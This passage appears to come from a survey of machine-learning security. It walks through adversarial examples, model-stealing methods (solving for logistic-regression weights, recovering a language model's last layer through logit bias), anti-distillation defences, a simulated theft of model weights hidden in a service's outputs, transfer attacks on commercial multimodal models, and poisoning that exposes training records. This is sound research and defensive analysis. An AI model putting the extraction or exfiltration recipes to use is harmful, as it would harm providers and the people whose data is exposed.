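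Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have smaller sets that lie further from a random image, and both predictions held across 18 networks. The most robust network still scored about 250, far above natural photographs. In a few categories with the lowest scores, around 80 to 140, the samples began to look recognisably like a horse, dog or deer.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, for two reasons. First, the comparison is a correlation, and adversarial training could produce both the robustness and the smaller sets. A better test would shrink the sets another way and check whether robustness increased. Second, the two measurements are not independent. The samples start as random noise, which varies in every direction, so if the set is close by, they hardly move and still look high-dimensional when they reach it.

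In a simplified model with ellipsoids, Salvatore and colleagues calculated that the expected squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set fills the space. The largest change that the 8/255 limit allows has a squared length of only 3. The model therefore correctly shows the distance shrinking, but the distance it gives is still too large. The measured distances for real networks do approach zero.

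Salvatore and colleagues object to the fragile-feature account because robust networks shrink the whole set of inputs they accept, rather than just ignoring particular features. But a network that adds up thousands of faint features would presumably also accept thousands of strange combinations of them, so both accounts may describe the same weakness. The feature experiments explain why a small change can carry information that a network uses, and the geometric ones explain why networks classify noise with confidence. Neither account has entirely displaced the linear argument, though Salvatore and colleagues note that the linear argument does not easily explain why attacks that take many small steps work so much better than those that take one.

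### Would more representative data help?

Suppose a provider collected a million more photographs from exactly the conditions in which the model will be used. If fragile features cause adversarial examples, the model would learn those features even better through ordinary training, because they do predict the label in representative data. If oversized categories are the cause, the new photographs would lie in the same few directions as the old ones and leave the network's output unconstrained everywhere else. On either account, a model can be fragile even when the representativeness assumption holds perfectly during training.

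More data helps if training includes the worst-case search. In Huang, Chen and Lin's comparison, an adversarially trained network reached 55.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the original 50,000 photographs. A similar network reached 63.4% with one million generated images added and 67.3% with 20 million, though it also trained for longer. Wu and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated images and tested their network with a 40-step search. Accuracy under this test was 73.6% after training on generated images alone, compared with 56.9% for real photographs alone.

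The program that generated these images had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training photographs, so the extra images were far more numerous than the originals but no more representative. That fits the proof that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. But the returns diminish quickly, since going from one million to 20 million images added only four points.

Theory does not settle whether enough data could remove the problem. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes proofs that every imperfect classifier has adversarial examples if the data are spread out in a certain way, but that a classifier without them can exist if each category occupies a small enough region. The low scores of natural photographs seem to favour the second case, but nobody has shown that photographs meet its conditions.

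### Do small-change limits describe real attackers?

An attacker trying to get a forbidden picture past a moderation system has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of the original. Goodfellow, who had helped establish experiments with this kind of limit, called them a "toy game" in 2018 and wrote on a slide that "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball" (the set of images within the limit). He defended them only as a tool for basic research. To score a model on an altered image, the experimenter has to know the correct answer, and asking people to label every attack is slow. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies. On this view, the limit should be as large as possible without changing the correct answer, and whether people can see the change matters little.

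Experiments with physical objects show that more realistic attacks can be quite different. Eykholt and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. The stickers are easy to see, change a few parts of the sign a great deal and the rest not at all, and have to work from many distances and angles. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves and had full knowledge of it, so the experiment shows that such an attack is possible but not that it would fool a commercial car.

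Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, removed the limit on how much an image can change. They used four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist small changes, the best of which has 62.3% robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255. An image generator produced pictures from scratch, and a search adjusted its settings until two of the classifiers assigned the picture different categories with high confidence, such as lion and race car. The search needed only the classifiers' output probabilities. Sixty people then chose between the two categories for a share of the resulting 1,008 images.

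Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of its own images, which is no better than chance. The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers on every image and each person's choice matched exactly one of them. The design did not guarantee that people would agree with one another, but the majority view of the others predicted a person's choice about 85% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images. These matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people, so resistance to small changes had not made them categorize images as people do.

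The limit is usually defended as a minimum test. Almost any attacker who can supply a digital image can also change it slightly, so a model that fails within the limit will also fail against someone with more freedom. Such failures are worth taking seriously if the attacker can find the change, which requires the model itself, many queries or a good surrogate. However, passing the test is no reason to trust a model. One of the 2023 networks in Huang, Chen and Lin's comparison has 70.7% robust accuracy under the limit it was trained for. It has 69.8% under a different limit, which caps the total length of the change at 0.5, while Wu and colleagues reached 86.1% by training for that limit. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which robustness to the worst of them was below random guessing.

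The test also works poorly on other kinds of data. Goodfellow noted that in malware detection, the relevant changes are those that keep the program working, however many bytes they alter. Likewise, a mail provider would learn more by testing its filter on reworded spam that still sells the product than by measuring how much each feature has changed.

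## Experiments on copying models and recovering their parts

An attacker who uses gradients to search for adversarial examples needs the model's parameters or a good substitute for them. The secure-model assumption is that outsiders have neither. Experiments since 2016 have tested this assumption against three kinds of theft, each requiring different access.

Component extraction recovers part of the model, such as a layer or its width. The thief needs a service that returns detailed numbers, usually probabilities, and gets a few exact facts about a model they still cannot run. Functional extraction trains a new model to behave like the original and needs only ordinary answers. The thief gets a working model, but its parameters are different and it may behave differently on questions the thief never asked. Weight theft requires access to the parameter files and gives the thief the original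 model to run, retrain or take apart.

For very simple models, the first two merge, because queries can reveal every parameter.

### Solving for every parameter of a small model

By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML offered machine learning as a service. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model, and some services let the customer charge others for each prediction. Most returned a probability with every answer. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could use these probabilities to copy the model.

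Their simplest target was logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. With $d$ inputs, a list of weights $w$ and a constant $\beta$, it computes

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

An attacker can undo the last step by taking the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}=w\cdot x+\beta$$

Each answer is therefore a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, so an attacker can solve for all of them with $d+1$ well-chosen queries. Suppose a lender scores loan applications using a secret weight of 2 on income, a secret weight of −1 on debt, and a secret constant of 0.5.

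| Query (income, debt) | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | The constant is 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | The weight on income is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | The weight on debt is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

After three queries the attacker can score any application for free. A query of (2, 0) in place of the third would have been useless, because the first two already determine its answer. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on what the lender spent, so a model trained on ten million loans takes the same three queries to copy as one trained on a hundred.

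The attack took an average of 41 queries, and at most 113, on logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues trained on public data. They then attacked models on two commercial services, which they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's models.

| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
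| BigML | Decision tree, credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs tested. The two attacks on Amazon cost 7 and 15 cents. Copying the income model took more queries partly because Amazon, by default, sorts each numerical input into bins before passing it to the model. The attackers had to find the bin edges by changing one input until the probability jumped. Those edges also reveal how the training data were distributed.

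Decision trees need another method because they have no equation to solve. A tree sends each input down a series of branches and gives the same answer to every input that reaches the same end point. The confidence values often differed between end points, so the attackers could use them to tell the end points apart. They changed one feature of an input at a time and watched for a new confidence value to work out where each branch divided.

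Tramèr and colleagues found that returning only the category, the obvious countermeasure, slows the attack but does not stop it. An attacker can take two inputs that get different answers and repeatedly halve the distance between them to locate the boundary precisely. For the linear models, this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as before. Another method needed fewer queries. It trained a rough copy, queried the points where the copy was least certain, and retrained it. After an average of 827 queries, which would have cost about 41 cents at Google's minimum price at the time, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs.

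They also copied small neural networks. Copying one with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, and the copy matched the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. Later researchers recovered deeper networks exactly, but only small ones built from a particular simple component. Language models are far larger, take words as inputs instead of numbers that an attacker can adjust, and contain parts that those methods cannot handle.

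### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, avoided these obstacles by starting from the output end. A language model turns a prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden vector $g(p)$. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix $W$ to get a score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

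A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The model's width, $h$, is much smaller than its vocabulary. Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so each list of 32,000 scores contains only 4,096 independent numbers.

A toy model with a width of 2 and four tokens shows how an outsider can exploit this. The second column holds the secret matrix, and the hidden vectors for three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0).

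| Token | Secret row of $W$ | Scores, prompt 1 | Scores, prompt 2 | Scores, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The attacker sees only the last three columns. The third of these is twice the second minus the first, and every later prompt will also give some combination of the first two. In linear algebra terms, the table of scores has rank 2, which equals the model's width.

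The same table reveals the secret matrix $W$ up to a linear change of coordinates. The attacker can use the scores for prompts 1 and 2 as a substitute for $W$, with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This substitute equals $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown 2-by-2 matrix. Its numbers differ from those in $W$, but the relations between tokens are the same. In both matrices, row C is the sum of rows A and B, and row D is twice row A minus row B.

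More queries cannot remove this uncertainty. A model with the matrix $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}g(p)$ gives exactly the same scores as the original, because $G$ and $G^{-1}$ cancel. Carlini and colleagues proved that some uncertainty of this kind remains for real transformers, the design behind today's language models. An attacker could in principle narrow $G$ down to a rotation or reflection, but the researchers knew of no efficient way to do it.

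With a real model, rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact combination of the others. The attacker instead measures how strongly the scores vary in each independent direction (the singular values of the table) and looks for a sudden drop. For five of six open models, the position of the drop gave the width to within one. For the smallest version of GPT-2, the attack found 757 instead of 768, and the model turned out to use only 757 directions at its normal numerical precision.

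### Getting the scores out of a commercial service

No commercial service returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's service returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, to steer the model towards particular words. By combining these two features, customers could recover the full list of scores.

Let R be the token that the model would normally rank first. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to four other tokens, so that they join R in the top five. If $y$ stands for the returned log-probabilities, the true score of each boosted token $i$ relative to R is

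$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

If the bias is 50 and the service returns −0.7 for token $i$ and −42.7 for R, then token $i$ normally scores 8 below R. Each query reveals four scores. To find the width $h$, the attacker needs scores for slightly more than $h$ tokens on each of slightly more than $h$ prompts. For a width of 2,048, that is about 4.2 million scores, or roughly a million queries at four scores each. Recovering the matrix takes more queries because it has a row for every token in the vocabulary.

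With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

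OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers extracted the full layer only for Ada and Babbage, then deleted the data. After the best linear change of coordinates, the typical error in a recovered weight was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random guesses in their tests on open models.

One layer is a small part of a large model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, $W$ has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is just under 2% of the parameters. In the 65-billion-parameter version, it is 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to continue into the layers below, because those are not linear. The width is more informative because it usually correlates with a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. From the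 scores, the researchers could also tell which of two common methods Ada and Babbage use to rescale their hidden vectors.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, either to block the attack or to make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested that providers drop the bias feature, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refuse requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. The last option only increases the number of queries the attack needs. An attacker who can set biases but sees no probabilities can adjust a token's bias until it just becomes the model's answer, then work out the token's score from the final bias. The researchers' best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

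### Adding noise to the scores

A provider that wants to keep offering probabilities could alter them enough to hide the model's width. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) tested this on Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* They note that major models no longer accept the kind of query used in 2024, so the defence is a precaution against other ways of getting the scores.

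Simple noise doesn't work. Adding the same random list to every answer leaves the rank almost unchanged. If the noise is fresh each time, the attacker can remove it by repeating a prompt and averaging the answers. About 40 repeats were enough in these experiments. Boyle and colleagues therefore computed the noise from the hidden vector and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so averaging doesn't remove it, and different prompts get noise that looks unrelated.

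Their preferred version first bends the scores with a smooth function that preserves their order, then adds this keyed noise to a quarter of them. It withstood every attack they tried. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 57.78% to 56.55%, whereas one of the cruder kinds of noise that also hid the width lowered it to 49.28%.

The defence harms honest users more than those accuracy figures show. It leaves the top choices mostly intact but changes the probabilities a great deal, so customers who pay for probabilities to judge the model's certainty get distorted ones. The evidence of security is also limited, because only the defence's designers have attacked it. They did break some of their own variants. When the noise was constant across tokens, an adapted attack estimated the width at about 3,600. Defences against adversarial examples have often passed their designers' tests and then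 failed when other researchers attacked them.

### Copying behaviour from ordinary answers

Functional extraction doesn't require any of these numbers. The thief sends the model prompts, saves its answers and trains another model on them. Companies use the same technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. Functional extraction is hard to defend against because the thief needs the same good answers as a paying customer.

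Jiang (2026) measured this conflict in *DistillGuard*. The model under attack was Qwen3-14B, and the copy started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. The copier sent 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general tasks, and trained the copy on the answers. Jiang tried nine defences that alter the answers: three strengths of paraphrasing, three rates of deliberately wrong answers, two limits on length, and removal of the reasoning, leaving only the final result. The table shows some of these defences. Its last two columns give the accuracy of the answers that honest users would receive.

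| Defence | Copy, maths | Copy, code | Honest users, maths | Honest users, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% | 98.8% |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% | 87.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% | 97.6% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% | 98.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% | 91.5% |

Most of the defences hurt customers more than the copier. Paraphrasing introduced bugs into the code that customers received but barely affected the copy. Only removing the reasoning clearly made the copy worse at mathematics, and it also made the service nearly useless for mathematics.

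Even that result is less encouraging than it looks because, according to Jiang, the copy's 31.4% was well below the smaller model's score before any copying. Training on answers alone had taught it to skip the reasoning. A thief who noticed this could go back to the original small model, or let it write its own reasoning and use the purchased answers to check the results.

The small model's starting ability also affects how the other rows should be read. Because the model was already capable, a defence that blocked all learning from the larger model might still leave a score close to 67.8%. The experiment compares defended copies with undefended ones, so it shows that these defences rarely make a copy worse, but not that they fail to protect what the larger model adds.

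### Defences against several copying methods

Jiang deliberately tested a naive copier. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared six copying methods. The simplest trains the copy directly on the original model's answers. Another keeps only the final answer text, and a third writes its own follow-up questions. The other three also use the copy's own attempts in training, for instance by rewarding the copy for preferring the original's answer to its own.

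Liu and colleagues used 1,000 queries to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to train copies that started from an 8-billion-parameter one. The copies averaged between 55.8% and 61.1% on six tests. The elaborate methods did at best marginally better than the plain one. More queries did not help much either, as the plain method reached 60.7% with 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000. A hundred answers can hardly have taught the smaller model much, so it probably had most of this ability from the start. The figures are useful for comparing methods, but they are poor evidence of how much ability a large copying effort could capture.

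The benchmark covers ten defences with four different aims.

| Aim | Defences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make answers less useful for training | ADS, DOGe, Trace Rewriting | Effects depended on the copying method. Trace Rewriting was the most consistent, but modest. |
| Leave a detectable mark in any copy | ADFP, GINSEW, Radioactivity | The mark often failed to appear in the copy. |
| Recognise a copier's queries | MMD, PRADA, SEAT | MMD and SEAT recognised machine-written follow-up questions. Queries drawn from ordinary sources mostly passed as normal. |
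| Test whether a finished model is a copy | DuFFin | It did not reliably rank copies above unrelated models. |

ADS weakened copies made with follow-up questions but had little effect on the plain method. A provider cannot choose which method a thief will use, so the relevant measure of a defence is its result against the method it handles worst.

Query detection harms honest users when it raises false alarms. Liu and colleagues measured the false alarm rate on four batches of 50 ordinary queries, so the result could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A provider with millions of customers would need a far more precise figure before suspending accounts.

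A thief who tries to remove the marks may end up with a worse copy. Liu and colleagues translated marked answers into French and back before training a copy on them. This weakened one of the marks, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6% and made its answers much less similar to the original model's. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy less but also removed less of the mark.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against thieves who spread their queries over many accounts to avoid notice, as in the copying campaigns that AI companies have reported, without making answers worse for ordinary users. A model's answers normally vary because the service uses fresh random numbers each time. The defence instead derives these numbers from the meaning of the query and from how often that account has asked something similar. A person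 who asks twice still gets two independent answers, but fifty accounts that each ask the same thing for the first time all get the same random numbers.

In the simplest case, where the prompt plays no role, $K$ accounts that each collect $T$ answers receive only $T$ different ones. The gap between the copy's training error and its error in use then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With 50 accounts, the gap is about seven times as large as it would be otherwise. Diao and colleagues also report worse copies in experiments on images, mathematics and code. The weak point is probably the sorting of queries by meaning. If a thief gave each account a different set of topics, the accounts would share few random numbers, and the thief could still collect one good answer to each question.

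### Smuggling the weights out of a data centre

Training on another model's answers produces a different, usually weaker model. An intruder who reaches the parameter files can copy the original. But a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 3.6 terabytes, and sending that much data out of a well-monitored data centre is likely to attract attention.

In January 2026, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated how much compression would help the thief. They stole nothing. They compressed small open models and put assumed compression ratios into a formula for an imaginary theft. In their scenario, the intruder already controls the server and can read the weights, but must hide them in the text, images or sound that the service sends to fake customer accounts. The time needed, in days, is

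$$T=\frac{M\times c}{E\times N\times s}$$

$M$ is the model's size in bits, and $c$ is the fraction that remains after compression. The service sends each user $E$ bits per day, the attacker uses $N$ fake accounts, and a share $s$ of the output can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance $q$ of noticing each day, a theft that takes $T$ days succeeds with probability $(1-q)^T$.

The table applies the formula to the highest values given for the attacker, which are 200,000 fake accounts and a tenth of all output used for hidden data. It assumes compression to 1/32 of the original size and a 0.1% chance of detection each day.

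| What an average user receives each day | Days without compression | Chance of success | Days with compression | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 | 0.2% | 188 | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 | 89% | 3.7 | 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 | 99.4% | 0.2 | nearly 100% |

In the second row, compression cuts the theft from months to days. But adding one image per user speeds up the theft even more than 32-fold compression does. The assumptions matter just as much. With 2,000 fake accounts instead of 200,000, the compressed theft in the second row takes a year. The fixed chance of detection also favours the attacker, because it doesn't rise even if they send a hundred times as much hidden data.

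### How far a stolen model can shrink

Companies already compress models to run them cheaply, commonly by a factor of two to four. Their compressed models must work immediately, whereas a thief can accept a damaged model and repair it after the theft. Brown and colleagues divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a codebook of typical groups. If a group has eight 16-bit weights and the codebook has 256 entries, an 8-bit entry number replaces 128 bits of weights, a 16-fold reduction, not counting the codebook. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way. After decompression, they repaired the model by training it on public text.

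They tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and repaired it with a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. At 1.15 bits per weight, it scored 54.9% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. An existing method designed for running models efficiently scored 23.5% at the same size, no better than guessing. At 0.58 bits, or about 28-fold compression, their method scored 48.4%.

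Compression of 100-fold and more has much weaker support. For Llama-3-70B, the average error in the weights stayed low down to 0.1 bits per weight, which would be 160-fold compression, but Brown and colleagues did not test whether that model could still answer questions. The one larger model they repaired, Qwen2-7B, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, though they gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. The 32-fold ratio in the simulation is therefore somewhat beyond anything they showed to work well.

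Brown and colleagues also tested defences that change the weights. Training a model to be harder to compress increased the thief's burden by only 3–10%. Another defence regularly transforms the weights so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together, but a thief can convert the pieces to a common form. The researchers got a single layer working again this way with little effort, though recovering a whole model was much harder.

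The third was a forensic watermark. Brown and colleagues spread a 128-bit message across one layer by making tiny changes to randomly chosen weights. The message recorded when and where a copy of the weights was in use, and embedding it took a tenth of a second. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. The watermark would help a company prove that a model is its own and find out which server leaked. It does not prevent theft, and Brown and colleagues did not test it against attempts to remove it. Heavy compression alone would disturb the weights far more than a short round of fine-tuning.

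Limits on outgoing data look more promising for prevention. A provider can keep the language model on servers that send out only text, and generate images and speech elsewhere. In the simulation, this moves the attacker from the second or third row of the table to the first. It would not stop an insider from carrying the files out on a drive, a case the scenario leaves out.

### What a defender can still treat as secret

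A provider cannot keep a model's behaviour secret from the people who pay to use it. It can withhold probabilities and reasoning, but honest users then lose them too. Users can also recover the parameters of a logistic regression or a small decision tree through a public interface, and withholding probabilities only makes this somewhat harder.

It is prudent to assume that a determined outsider can learn a large language model's width and perhaps its last layer. Interfaces no longer expose them as cheaply as they did in early 2024, but Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as unrestricted control over how randomly the model picks its words, might also leak scores. The remaining parameters are reasonably safe from someone who can only send queries, but their safety from an intruder depends on the security of the servers and network around them.

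Of a provider's secrets, the keys used to generate the noise, watermarks and random numbers fit Kerckhoffs's principle best, because the provider can replace a leaked key but cannot make stolen weights secret again.

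## Experiments in which one attack prepares another

An attacker who has copied a model can use the copy to search for adversarial examples in private, which makes the original easier to fool. In other experiments, poisoned training data made a model reveal other people's records, and models trained on another model's outputs picked up behaviour that nobody could see in those outputs. A provider who plans for each attack separately will underestimate an attacker who combines them.

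### Fooling a service through a surrogate

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked image classifiers that they could reach only through online services. They used only the category that the service returned for each image they sent.

Their first target was a classifier of handwritten digits on a service called MetaMind. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the service label them, and trained a small surrogate network on the answers. They then altered each image slightly and asked for labels again:

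$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_c(x)\big)$$

Here $F_c$ is the surrogate's score for the label $c$ that the service assigned to $x$, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The new images are shifted in directions in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, so their labels are more informative than those of random images. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds.

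The surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the service, yet 78.7% of the adversarial examples made using it also fooled the service. For a surrogate that started from 150 digits in a standard collection, the rate was 84.2%.

Amazon's and Google's services were easier to fool. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries, which cost well under a dollar at Google's prices then, to train a simple linear surrogate. Amazon's model misclassified 96.2% of the digits they altered using this surrogate, and Google's misclassified 88.9%. With 2,000 better-chosen queries, the rate for Google rose to 97.7%. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, they counted any wrong answer as a success, and they could change each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be obvious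 in a photograph.

Surrogates also defeat defences that only hide a model's slopes. Papernot and colleagues trained one network to resist changes of up to 0.15, then attacked it with changes of 0.3. The one-step attack succeeded 10.1% of the time when it used the network's own slopes, and 38.5% when it used a surrogate's. The attacker with less access did better because this defence had the same flaw as the obfuscated gradients described earlier. Training against changes of 0.3 cut the surrogate attack's success rate to 1.3%.

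### Why errors transfer

The linear argument explains why a rough copy can be good enough. Let the target have weights $w_i$ and the surrogate weights $v_i$. The attacker moves each feature by $\varepsilon$ according to the sign of $v_i$. If the target's weights all have the same absolute size, and the two models' signs agree on a share $a$ of the features, the target's score falls by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i) = (2a-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

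In the earlier example of a colour image with 150,528 features, an attacker who knew every weight could lower the score by 5.9. An attacker using a surrogate with only 60% of the weights' signs right could lower it by about 1.2, which is nearly 80 times the typical effect of random noise. Changing each pixel value by 5/255 instead of 1/255 would increase that drop to about 5.9.

Neural networks aren't linear, but Papernot and colleagues found that the slopes of their surrogates were correlated with those of the targets. The experiments on fragile features suggest this happens because separately trained networks will probably all learn a faint pattern if it predicts the category in widely used data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) fits this explanation, since transfer between detectors depended on whether they shared a network design, earlier training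 or training data. The factor that mattered most varied with the attack.

Some attacks do not transfer from one model to another. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks on the input, which all models share, from attacks on a model's internal representations, which can differ even between models that behave alike. The second kind worked on the attacked model but failed on others unless their representations were aligned with the attacked model's. They use this to explain why, in two earlier studies, images designed to make chatbots break their rules did not transfer to other models.

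### Transfer to commercial models in 2026

Making a model give a specific wrong answer is harder than causing just any mistake. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) noted that adversarial examples targeted in this way transferred poorly between models, particularly to those trained on large datasets. They now transfer much better, and attackers often don't need to copy the target model first, because they can use public models as surrogates.

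Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used ordinary projected gradient descent on several public versions of CLIP to alter eight photographs of famous historical events. They changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, until CLIP's internal description of each photograph resembled the words "fake news". They then asked six commercial or open models whether each photograph was authentic, five times per photograph. The share of answers that called the event fake ranged from 37.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview.

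In another test, the researchers altered photographs of ten celebrities to resemble one another. Four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of the 90 pairings, but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22% to 54%. Prominent text in an image also made the attack harder, and pictures of medicine boxes needed changes four times as large.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five public models and a limit of 16/255. In August 2026 they tested 1,000 pairs of images on each of five recent commercial models. Success rates ranged from 55.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and averaged 66.7%. Simple defences helped only a little. In a smaller test on six slightly older models, JPEG compression reduced the average success rate from 85.5%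 to 80.3%, and the best of six defences reduced it to 58.7%.

However, the definition of success was loose. An attack counted if another language model gave the descriptions of the altered image and the intended one a similarity score of at least 0.5 out of 1. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results for a threshold of 0.9, where its own attack succeeded only 3% to 15% of the time on commercial models. So attackers can often get a model to describe roughly the image they intended, but seldom to match it closely. A rough match may be enough for a seller who wants a shopping assistant to identify a cheap watch as a luxury one.

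Query limits do little against this kind of attack, because the attacker can make the image without querying the target model. A few queries can still help the attacker check that the image works before publishing it.

### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

Poisoning can also help an attacker learn what else is in the training data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) mainly studied membership inference, or working out whether a particular record was used in training. Membership alone can be sensitive, since taking part in a medical trial may reveal a diagnosis.

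Tramèr and colleagues looked for poison that would make the model's output on a record depend as much as possible on whether the original record was in the training data. Planting many correct copies of the record would not achieve this, because the model would then fit the record well with or without the original.

The idea is easiest to see in a classifier that takes a majority vote among the five nearest training examples. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain picture, correctly labelled "ship", is in the training data. The attacker adds two copies labelled "ship", two labelled "truck", and a slightly altered copy labelled "truck", then queries the classifier once with the picture. If the original is present, the five nearest examples are the original and the four exact copies, so "ship" wins by three votes to two. If it is absent, the altered copy takes its place and "truck"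 wins.

With neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues planted copies of the target example, all with the same wrong label. The model learns the wrong answer, so the correctly labelled original, if present, becomes an outlier with an unusually strong influence. For one picture of a ship, the model's confidence in the right label was above 99.9% whether or not the picture had been in the training data. With 16 mislabelled copies, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the picture had been in the training data and at most 2.4% if it had not. Any value above 2.4% therefore showed that the model had been trained on the picture.

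| What the attacker tries to learn | Poison per target | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a CIFAR-10 photograph was in the training data | 8 copies (0.03%) | Finds 7% of those present | Finds 59% |
| A person's sex in census data | 16 copies (0.07%) | Finds 1% of the women | Finds 30% |
| A six-digit number in a text collection | 64 passages (0.3%) | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses |

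The first two rows allow one false alarm per thousand negative cases. In the last row, the attacker also chose the text that came before the secret number, which is a strong assumption.

False alarms matter because an attacker needs to know which guesses to trust. Suppose 1,000 photographs were in the training data and 1,000 were not, and the attacker wants to find half of those that were. Without poison, the attacker also wrongly flags 240 of the others, about a third of all the photographs flagged. With poison, the attacker wrongly flags about one in every 2,000 photographs that were not in the training data.

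Poisoning did the most harm to the records that had been safest. Among the 5% of photographs that were hardest to detect, adding four mislabelled copies of each raised the share detected from 0.1% to 43%. People whose records look ordinary therefore can't rely on that for protection.

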